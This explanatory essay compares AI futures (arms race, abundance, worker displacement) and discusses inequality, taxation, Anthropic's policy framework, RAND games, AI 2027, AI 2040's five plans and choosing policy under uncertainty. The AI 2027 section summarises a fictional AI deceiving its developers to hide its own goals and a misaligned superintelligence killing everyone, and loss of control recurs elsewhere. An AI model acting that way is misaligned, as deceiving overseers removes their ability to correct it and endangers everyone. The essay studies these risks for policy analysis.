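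Small savers also can't easily invest in AI companies that haven't sold shares to the public. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to push the Gini coefficient for income to perhaps 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich also save more and earn higher returns, inequality could keep rising until a few people own nearly everything.

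Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot but doubts that it would approach 100 percent. That would happen only if machines could replace people perfectly at every task, or if owners kept accumulating capital forever. Fast progress hinders accumulation because it makes machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, new machines must earn 33 percent a year to be worth buying. For capital to grow without limit, they would have to keep earning that much no matter how many machines already existed.

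This is a strong objection to the claim that labour's share will fall to zero, but a weaker one to the worry about inequality. If owners of capital received 70 percent of all income and most people owned almost no shares, incomes would be far less equal than they are now.

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, finds it contradictory to imagine AI powerful enough to do everything while today's property laws survive, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He may be right, but if property law collapsed, whoever controlled the machines by force would probably replace their legal owners, which might be worse for everyone else.

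### AI companies that rival governments

Companies that own the leading AI systems could gain more political power than their wealth alone would give them. A government that drew much of its revenue from two or three AI companies would be afraid to anger them. If it also ran its tax office, courts and army on their models, a company could threaten to cut off the service or influence the advice officials received. Drago and Laine compare a company that has AGI to a new country that appears overnight, with more people than any other and faster, cheaper workers.

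For now, governments control the courts, the police and the permits for data centres. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that they can punish even a leading developer. According to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, governments are likely to respond to a near monopoly in AI with policies that cut the company's profits. The article raises the questions of how the company would then repay its large debts and whether a financial crisis would follow. A government that feared such a crisis might protect the monopoly instead.

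Companies and governments could also share interests. Jedlička describes American AI as a network of large technology companies, investors and government agencies, which Washington regards as vital to its military strength. Citizens could lose influence over such an alliance even if no company overpowered the state.

### RAND's games about economic disruption

RAND has used tabletop games, in which people play decision-makers in an imagined crisis, to explore how leaders might respond to mass displacement of workers. Its report *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026) draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, with players from government, business and civil society.

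The games used two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". In the second, which Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential* (2026) describes, players acted as business and civil society leaders dealing with problems that AI had caused. RAND's games about AGI generally begin with an acute crisis that is also a sign of larger changes to come. In the format that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the players work out what the crisis means.

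In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. They also identified the plans and capabilities they thought leaders would need if public trust, economic stability and technical control all began to fail. Sytsma and his co-authors conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

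RAND wrote mass displacement into the scenarios, so the players' alarm is not evidence that it will happen. Playing 26 games makes it less likely that one unusual group determined the findings, but every group started from RAND's assumptions. A few hours of discussion can't reproduce the behaviour of millions of voters, investors and unemployed workers.

Games are more useful for finding gaps in preparation. For example, players might discover that no agency has the authority to pay people who have never held a job. Girven, a co-author of the RAND report, describes the games as a growing base of evidence about the human side of AGI policy. They seem to provide evidence of how experienced people reason under pressure, but not of how the economy would behave.

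### How the remedies work

Most proposals for sharing the gains from AI concentrate on income. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay from Google DeepMind, also judge eleven policies by whether they preserve people's agency and democratic power. The main remedies differ considerably on that point:

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness | Effect on people's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
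| Unemployment insurance | Pays part of a lost wage for a limited time | Assumes there is another job to find | Little, once payments end |
| Basic income | Pays every adult the same amount | Expensive, because it also pays people who don't need it | Makes people depend on the government |
| Tax on capital | Takes part of owners' wealth or returns | Owners may invest less or move abroad | Limits the power of the largest owners |
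| Tax on compute | Makes AI more expensive to run | Also taxes AI that helps workers | Slows displacement while workers still have leverage |
| Public wealth fund | The state owns shares and pays out the returns | Officials may misuse the fund | Depends on how well voters control the state |
| Wider share ownership | People own shares and receive dividends themselves | Takes years to build up, and people may sell | Gives people property of their own |

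Taxes raise money and the other measures distribute it, so governments would need to combine them. Each adult's payment would depend on how much AI adds to output. The table below assumes that the American economy would produce $30 trillion a year without AI, and that 270 million adults share the proceeds of a 20 percent tax on whatever AI adds. The first three rows use the increases in output from Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030, and the last assumes that output triples.

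| Increase in output | Extra output | Tax revenue | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | $0.48 trillion | $0.1 trillion | $360 |
| 8.3% | $2.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $1,840 |
| 32.4% | $9.7 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $7,200 |
| 200% | $60 trillion | $12 trillion | $44,400 |

Even in the third row's scenario, with 11.9 percent unemployment, the payment is only $30 trillion × 0.324 × 0.2 / 270 million = $7,200 a year, or $600 a month. If the government gave the same money only to the unemployed, about 20 million people would each receive roughly $96,000 a year. A basic income large enough to live on is therefore hard to pay for until AI has made the country several times richer, but support for displaced workers is affordable much earlier.

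The calculation optimistically assumes that the tax doesn't discourage investment and that the government keeps its existing revenue. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026) reports that taxes on labour supply two thirds of US federal revenue, which totals about $5 trillion a year. If total wages fell by half while output tripled, the government would lose around $1.7 trillion. Replacing that revenue first would reduce the payment in the last row to about $38,000. A real government would also have to tax something it can measure, such as profits, consumption or compute, because nobody can observe what the economy would have produced without AI.

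A negative income tax would cost less than a basic income because it pays only people with low incomes. For example, a government could guarantee everyone $12,000 and withdraw 40 cents for each dollar they earn. Someone earning $10,000 would receive $8,000, and payments would stop at an income of $30,000. A Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 measures and recommends a gradual strategy built around a negative income tax. Its evaluation relied on automated agents, so the ranking partly reflects the judgement of AI systems.

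Economists disagree about how generous unemployment benefits should be. The Chicago Booth article warns that high benefits force employers to offer higher wages, so employers create fewer jobs. Anthropic (2026) cites research on the Great Recession and the COVID-19 pandemic which found that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. That evidence comes from slumps after which the jobs came back.

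### Anthropic's plan for three levels of unemployment

Anthropic published its Economic Policy Framework in June 2026. The plan, which covers the United States, adds stronger measures as unemployment rises:

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts for all Americans, training grants, easier licensing, tax credits for companies that retain workers, and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs |
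| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically, help for the hardest-hit industries, and payments to people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job |
| Above historical peaks | Income support that lasts for years and moves towards the same amount for everyone, new taxes, and possibly a basic income, public wealth funds or shares in AI companies |

If unemployment reached 10 percent, Anthropic would also support rules that slow the displacement of workers, provided they applied to every company. It argues that a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals.

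The investment accounts come first because they need time to grow. The federal government already puts money into accounts for newborns, and Anthropic wants to extend them to young adults and to workers in occupations exposed to AI. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, these accounts can currently hold only index funds. Anthropic wants to allow them to hold shares in AI companies too, which would address part of Trammell and Patel's concern about private firms.

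Governments measure unemployment every month and most people understand it, but it can miss a decline in entry-level hiring like the recent one. Anthropic accepts that governments should also watch wages, labour force participation and the labour share.

The larger problem with the plan is that it leaves most redistribution until unemployment has passed its historical peaks, when workers might already have lost much of their leverage. Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but isn't yet ready to recommend a particular tax for that stage. It lists higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and charges on AI use as candidates. If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, voters should decide on those taxes before they need the money.

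### Why taxing across borders is hard

Companies can move new investment to another country more easily than workers can move their families. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to widen this difference. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its tax, so the investor puts all the returns into the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the lower-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years. If capital earns 100 percent a year, this takes about seven months. Automated factories also don't need a skilled workforce nearby, so a thinly populated country could attract them with low taxes.

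Most tax havens today have small economies, so other governments can punish them. In a fully automated world, a haven that attracted enough robots could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel therefore think limiting inequality would require a worldwide tax on capital. They hope AI could help governments detect cheating and enforce an agreement, but admit this hope is slim.

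Albrecht thinks even a worldwide tax could hurt workers. If investors insist on earning 5 percent after tax and a government takes half of their returns, machines must return 10 percent before tax. Companies then buy fewer machines, so each worker produces less and earns less. Lower wages are a serious problem while most people still live on them, but they matter less as wages become a smaller part of income, especially if people receive the tax revenue.

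Land and minerals can't move abroad, which makes them attractive to tax. But natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, so a tax on them could not pay for much redistribution. A consumption tax is also harder to escape by moving a factory, because governments collect it where people buy things. But rich people who save most of their income can put off paying it for decades, and may hope that a later government will lower the rate.

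Countries without AI companies would be in the worst position. Poor countries have often caught up by combining imported machines with cheap labour, but cheap labour would no longer help them if machines did all the work. They would also have little AI income to tax. Anthropic notes that only 52 percent of the world's people have any social protection. Even if rich countries agreed to share the gains, many poor countries would therefore first have to set up a system for paying people.

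## How the scenarios combine and how to compare them

A worldwide tax on capital would need the cooperation of states that may be racing each other to build superintelligence, so what happens to workers depends partly on the arms race. Worker displacement also affects the race, so a government that plans for only one of the three scenarios may make another worse.

### How the scenarios affect each other

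Fear of a rival state makes it harder to protect workers. A tax on compute would slow displacement and raise money for people who lose their jobs, but it would also make the next AI model more expensive to train. A government that thinks it is in a race may reject the tax for that reason. Proposed safety rules already face a similar objection. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the newsletter writer thezvi complains that opponents routinely dismiss proposed restrictions by saying the United States would lose to China.

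Profits from replacing workers also help pay for the arms race. Suppose AI takes over the work of 10 million employees who earn $60,000 a year, and AI companies charge a third of those wages for it. They would collect $200 billion a year, nearly twice what private investors put into American AI in 2024, and could spend much of it on chips. A state that slowed displacement would reduce this revenue.

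Rapid displacement of workers could weaken the state that is ahead. Angry voters might block new data centres, and builders might strike while they are still needed to build power plants. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of a country's strategy for competing in AI. Unrest could also lead a government to seek an agreement with its rivals to slow AI down, or to blame its troubles on a foreign enemy and race harder.

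Abundance can also start an arms race. In *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines the American economy growing 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy 100 percent. Both countries would be getting rich quickly, but if their economies started at the same size, America's would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years, and China would have reason to fear the United States.

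An agreement between states to slow AI development could help workers as well as reduce the danger of war. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios, expects that a slowdown would reduce job losses, the concentration of power and the risk of losing control of AI. If AI took over the jobs of 30 percent of America's 170 million workers in three years, 17 million people a year would need new work or another income. If this took 15 years, the number would be 3.4 million a year, and governments would have time to build up investment accounts or public wealth funds.

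The scenarios differ in who has to act and how soon anyone would notice:

| Scenario | Who acts | Key premise | Main harm or benefit | Time scale | Earliest sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Governments, and the companies they support or restrict | A lead in AI gives power that rivals cannot match or take away | War or loss of control | Months to years, beginning before superintelligence exists | Governments tighten chip controls and secrecy |
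| Abundance | Developers, manufacturers and regulators | Machines can do nearly all work, including physical work | Cures, cheap goods and an end to poverty | Years for knowledge, longer for goods | AI discoveries pass trials and reach customers faster |
| Displacement | Employers | AI does most tasks, including new ones, for less than a worker's wage | Lost income and political influence | Years, beginning before AGI | Companies hire fewer beginners in exposed occupations |

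The first signs of an arms race and of worker displacement may already be here. The US tightened its export controls on chips in November, and job prospects for young workers have worsened in occupations exposed to AI. But both developments could also happen in a much milder future, since states restrict exports in ordinary trade disputes and companies hire fewer beginners when business is slow.

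### Sorting futures with questions

*Five Worlds of AI*, by Aaronson and Barak, sorts futures with yes-or-no questions. If AI progress soon stalls, the result is "AI-Fizzle". If it doesn't, the next question is whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form. If it does, the result is "Futurama" when AI does mostly good and "AI-Dystopia" when it does mostly harm. If superhuman AI instead transforms civilisation completely, the result is either "Singularia", with unlimited abundance, or "Paperclipalypse", with human extinction.

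Aaronson and Barak's Futurama and AI-Dystopia scenarios have similar technical assumptions. In Futurama, AI reduces poverty and gives more people access to food, health care and education. In AI-Dystopia, it causes massive job losses, enriches a tiny elite and takes away people's ability to refuse orders. Aaronson and Barak add that some people might see the same future as Futurama and others as AI-Dystopia. The abundance and displacement scenarios are similarly related, because the same machines could lead to either or both.

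The two computer scientists assign no probabilities, and they accept that the future may mix several worlds or move from one to another. They use the worlds mainly to show how much the right policy depends on which world one expects. Regulation hardly matters if AI fizzles, Futurama needs antitrust rules to keep it from becoming AI-Dystopia, and only the most drastic measures might prevent Paperclipalypse. An arms race is not a separate world because it is a way of reaching an outcome, and it could lead to several of these worlds.

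*Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) draws a larger tree of scenarios that includes rivalry. If people build superintelligence that follows its operators' intentions, the outcome depends on how many such systems there are. One leads to a "World State", a few to "Power Concentration" and many to "MAD World". Without superintelligence, the result is a "Permanent Underclass" if weaker AI still automates almost all jobs. Otherwise it is "Enduring Complementarity", in which work still requires both people and machines.

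Such a tree is easy to follow, but it puts each future on a single branch. Borretti's underclass appears only where nobody builds superintelligence, although workers could also lose their livelihoods in a world where several states threatened each other with superintelligent systems.

### Combining assumptions

Another method is to list the main uncertainties, give each a few possible values, and choose combinations that make sense. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to develop five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many organisations develop the best systems. They include a plateau in AI's abilities, domination by a few companies, competition between states, and a rapid takeoff in which AI improves itself.

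Each scenario has two endings. In "Big AI", agents become very capable but still need human supervision, and a handful of American companies dominate. In one ending, tireless AI agents drive growth while human workers are left behind. In the other, those companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. Both endings start from the same assumptions, which shows that technology alone does not settle the outcome.

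*AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, uses a similar method. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, start with how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. They describe five possible rates of progress. Even with only two levels of control and three possible numbers of developers, that makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations. They chose five scenarios for a workshop of about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa in March 2025:

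| Scenario for 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stalls near its current level | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced AI short of AGI | People gradually lose influence | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast, automated war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves humanity |
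| Uncontrollable superintelligence | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose these scenarios because they illustrate neglected dangers, not because they are the most likely. Three of the five scenarios contain superintelligence by 2030, but they were not chosen by likelihood, so this doesn't mean the chance is three in five. The different sets of scenarios are also not independent forecasts. For example, the Centre for Future Generations sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*.

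### AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows one possible future step by step instead of comparing many. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work. He and his co-authors started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next. They threw away several drafts before they reached one they found plausible, which became the "race" ending. They then wrote an alternative, the "slowdown" ending.

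The AI Futures Project's story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has lied to them about research into how AI models work internally. They suspect it lied because the research could reveal that it is pursuing goals of its own. The news leaks and causes an outcry, and OpenBrain must decide whether to continue at full speed or go back to a less capable model. The evidence is frightening but uncertain, and China is only a few months behind. The company and defence officials who make the decision would also lose a lot of power by slowing down.

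In the AI 2027 scenario, a misaligned superintelligence eventually kills everyone if AI development does not slow down. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) summarises the slowdown ending, in which the US government centralises compute and outside researchers help to build a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company leaders and officials. Its public release leads to rapid growth. China's superintelligence is weaker and misaligned, and the United States offers China resources in space in return for cooperation. This ending combines an arms race with abundance and a peace deal, but it leaves a few people with enormous power.

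The technical forecasts in AI 2027 have held up fairly well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the steps from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which take up 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, they would end in late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, which would delay these steps unless AI speeds up research enough to compensate.

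They were assessing their own work, but outsiders reached similar conclusions. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a review by *MIT Technology Review*, which found the story largely correct about AI companies' revenue, data centre spending, power use, coding and hacking. The review also cites Johannes Haus, a consultant who turned the story into 66 testable hypotheses and until recently put progress at about 70 percent of the projections. The story's forecasts about society, the economy and regulation were much less accurate.

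That is a serious weakness for anyone using *AI 2027* to compare the three scenarios, because all three depend on how governments, employers and voters respond. The successful forecasts also come from the early part of the story. Accurate forecasts of revenue and power use do not show that a superintelligent system would deceive its developers, or that officials would have a clear moment to choose.

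### AI 2040 and its five plans

*AI 2027* offered no plan for avoiding disaster, so Kokotajlo's team wrote one. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is mainly a recommendation, although it also predicts what would happen if governments followed it. In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American election, and in 2029 the new administration chooses among five plans:

| Plan | What the United States does | Main difficulty |
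|---|---|---|
| A: coordinated slowdown | Makes a verified deal with China | China may refuse, cheat or leave |
| B: fight China | Sabotages rival projects to gain time | Sabotage could start a war |
| C: burn the lead | Spends its lead on alignment research | The lead may last only months |
| D: race | Builds superintelligence as fast as possible | People may lose control of it |
| S: shut it all down | Seeks a complete halt | Support may be hard to win and keep |

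Under Plan A, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Alexander says the team thinks inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The team estimates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to cause an intelligence explosion.

The two governments then raise a common limit on AI's abilities. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, and use these systems to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030. Companies have to publish their AI research, which makes dangerous work easier to spot and lets other companies and countries catch up.

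The deal also has to provide for its own possible collapse. Chips will have become more plentiful while it lasted, so a new race would be even faster than the one it prevented. The data centres built under the deal are therefore destroyed if it fails, an idea the team calls "mutually assured compute destruction". In a comment on the Alignment Forum, one of MAIM's creators complained that *AI 2040* did not credit that earlier proposal.

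Life would still change quickly under Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Kokotajlo describes economic growth of about 85 percent a year by 2032–33. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a "citizens' dividend". According to Alexander, the dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033. With the 20 percent tax used in the earlier calculation, AI would have to more than double American output to fund that payment.

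Plan A therefore leads to both abundance and the displacement of nearly all workers, under an agreement that restrains the arms race. Nearly everyone would depend on a government payment, which *Gradual Disempowerment* warns could weaken voters. The team hopes to limit this danger by spreading advanced AI among many companies and countries and by publishing the values that developers train into it. These measures could stop one company from dominating, but they would not restore the leverage people get from being needed at work.

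### Objections to the 2029 deal

A common objection is that China would never agree to stay behind and the United States would never agree to give up its lead. Alexander replies that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. This makes it more plausible that China would sign, but less plausible that the United States would. China's rejection of Amodei's call to pace AI development suggests that its government would want firm guarantees of equality.

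Even a signed deal might not last. Alexander points out New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran held barely two years. Plan A needs to last more than a decade while the technology it restricts becomes much more valuable.

Other critics fear the powers that governments would need. The writer Ramez Naam, quoted by thezvi, accepts that the team means to prevent authoritarianism but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". Monitoring a few large data centres seems much less intrusive than monitoring what people do on their own computers. But Alexander expects dangerous AI to need less hardware over time, so an agreement that lasted for decades might eventually require monitoring personal computers too.

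Publishing all AI research is also hard to undo. A commenter on the Alignment Forum warned that people could use new techniques to make freely available models dangerous. If the deal then failed, governments could destroy data centres, but people would still know the published techniques.

Some people would go further and stop development altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using existing AI. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks attempting it might persuade leaders to switch to Plan S. The AI Futures Project worries that a complete halt would be unstable because countries would get too few benefits to stay in the agreement.

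Others want to prepare for a world without a deal. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues against the view that careful companies must stop on their own and only raise awareness. If a global pause is impossible, he wants the safety-minded leaders to pause together for as long as their lead allows and spend that time on alignment. But this plan gives them a reason to build a longer lead first, which puts more pressure on everyone behind them.

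Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Combining these estimates gives only a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

### Why a good story can mislead

Every step added to a scenario makes it less likely, even though the extra detail can make it feel more likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although its scenario could happen only if the first group's did too.

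Readers can easily make the same mistake with Plan A, which needs an American president to propose the deal, China to accept it and the agreement to last. After following the negotiations year by year, they may overestimate the chance that all three will happen.

Unlikely events in a scenario are not a reason to expect that little will happen. thezvi points out that unlikely things happen all the time, and that a scenario without any would be even less likely. It makes more sense to judge the broad type of future than the exact story. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, argues that verification and transparency would still help if governments carried out only part of the plan.

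Detail also makes mistakes easier to find. Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A* that plans nobody has worked out concretely are more likely to contain hidden contradictions. A writer can propose an "international agreement" without considering what happens to the chips if it fails, but has to address that question when describing the following year.

Authors also tend to favour the future that suits them. The better of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 follows from policies that would help Anthropic. *AI 2040* has a similar weakness, because the United States makes only good decisions while other countries behave as the authors expect them to in real life. Alexander, who defends the plan in *AI 2040*, contributed text to that paper and co-wrote *AI 2027*. The forecaster Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, still found it hard to tell which parts were goals and which were there for realism.

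One good test of a scenario is whether its authors have written a version in which their own policy goes wrong. *AI 2040* considers aggressive Chinese cheating and officials who approve a flawed safety case. A harder test would be to let opponents of its plan write the American side of the story.

### If AI spreads slowly

All three scenarios could be wrong about the pace of change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe AI as a "normal technology" that will spread over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Hospitals, banks and courts may also have to change how they work before AI makes a large difference to them.

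None of the three scenarios would then happen in a strong form. States would compete over AI without expecting to win everything, economic growth would rise modestly, and most workers would have time to change jobs.

Some evidence from 2026 supports this view. The share of American businesses paying for AI barely rose in August, and by July unemployment had not risen more among workers exposed to AI than among other workers. *AI 2027* also fits this view, since it forecast society and the economy poorly and was much closer on what AI could do than on what people would do with it.

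Most of the evidence against it concerns AI's abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September.

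The 2025 "Plateau" scenario by Özcan and colleagues, an example of the slow view, assumed that a shortage of good data would stall progress, agents would struggle with long tasks, investment would dry up and companies would adopt AI gradually. Only the assumption about gradual adoption looks sound. By late 2026, agents could carry out long tasks and buyers were still adding computing power rapidly.

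Slow adoption is also a weaker objection to the arms race scenario than to the other two. An AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to change. Kokotajlo complains that companies are automating their own jobs first, and would prefer they did so last. Superintelligence could therefore arrive while the economy still looked fairly normal, and displacement and abundance might follow much later.

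Even if AI stopped improving, it would still have large effects. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect companies and governments to spend years finding uses for the systems of 2026. Kokotajlo expects today's AI to change society about as much as the internet did, over roughly 20 years. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says he doesn't know whether AI is a normal technology or superintelligence is close (quoted by thezvi). A government with the same uncertainty needs a way to choose policies without resolving it first.

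### Choosing a policy without knowing the future

Suppose a government can accelerate AI development, negotiate a slowdown, or prepare at home with income support, cyber defences and better monitoring. The table gives each policy an invented score from 0 to 100 in each scenario. The number in brackets is the regret, meaning how far the score is below the best score in that column.

| Policy | Arms race | Abundance | Displacement | Largest regret |
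|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 20 (50) | 100 (0) | 30 (40) | 50 |
| Slow down | 70 (0) | 40 (60) | 60 (10) | 60 |
| Prepare | 40 (30) | 80 (20) | 70 (0) | 30 |

For simplicity, the table treats the scenarios as if only one of them could happen. A fuller version would need eight columns, one for each combination of the three scenarios happening or not.

The usual way to choose a policy is to multiply its score in each scenario by that scenario's probability and add the results. If abundance has a 70 percent chance and the others 15 percent each, accelerating scores 0.15 × 20 + 0.7 × 100 + 0.15 × 30 = 77.5. Preparing scores 72.5 and slowing down 47.5, so the government should accelerate. But if the chance of abundance is 50 percent and that of an arms race 35 percent, preparing scores 64.5 and accelerating only 61.5. Few people could say with confidence which set of probabilities is more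 accurate.

The worst outcome matters just as much. If accelerating in an arms race led to a loss of control and scored −100 instead of 20, its overall score would be only 59.5 with the original probabilities. Preparing would then be the better choice, even though abundance would still be by far the most likely scenario.

A government that does not trust its probabilities can choose the policy with the smallest worst regret. In the table, that policy is preparing, which never scores more than 30 points below the best choice. But this result also depends on the invented scores. Slowing down scores only 40 under abundance because it delays cures and growth. Alexander would dispute that number, since he expects cancer to be cured by 2035 in the slower world of Plan A. If the score were 75, the largest regret from slowing down would fall to 25, and slowing down would become the best choice by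 this rule.

The choice also depends on which scenarios are in the table. Suppose we add a fourth, in which AI spreads slowly. In it, accelerating scores 60, slowing down 20 and preparing 50. Slowing down then has a regret of 40, so preparing is again the best choice even if slowing down scores 75 under abundance. thezvi concedes this danger when he says that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

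### Keeping options open

A government may also be able to wait and learn more. If it could find out which scenario was coming and still choose any of the three policies, its average score with the original probabilities would be 0.15 × 70 + 0.7 × 100 + 0.15 × 70 = 91. That is 13.5 points better than accelerating at once, so keeping all three policies available would be worth a loss of up to 13.5 points.

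RAND recommends an approach of this kind for the United States. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its "Freedom of Action" strategy, which calls for spending money now on things that would be useful in many futures. They include AI safety research, ways to verify agreements, better information about foreign AI projects, emergency plans, and help for citizens and companies facing disruption. RAND identifies five questions whose answers would favour different policies:

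| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is dangerous AI close? | Gain time and build defences | There is a stronger case for faster development |
| Can people and advanced AI live together stably? | Build and use advanced AI | Restrain or suppress it |
| Can states agree to hold back? | Cooperate | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one state gain a decisive strategic advantage? | Acting alone may make sense | No state can dictate terms |
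| Can states suppress each other's AI programmes? | Deterrence is possible | Others can carry on regardless |

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy mostly resembles pure acceleration. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on brakes, seatbelts or headlights. An earlier RAND paper, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025), compared six strategies and identified several "no-regret" steps that could form the basis of a wider strategy.

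But options can disappear. An intelligence explosion might leave too little time to switch policies, and workers who have lost their leverage may be unable to demand a share of the gains later. Some options also interfere with each other. For example, if a country builds enough data centres to win a race in case negotiations fail, China could become less willing to negotiate.

Buterin suggests that supporters and opponents of a slowdown agree in advance on what would change their minds, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent. Each side might accept because it expects events to prove it right. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep such an agreement, since AI developers have already passed several supposed red lines without stopping. An unemployment trigger could also come too late in an arms race, which might be most dangerous while most people still had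 jobs.
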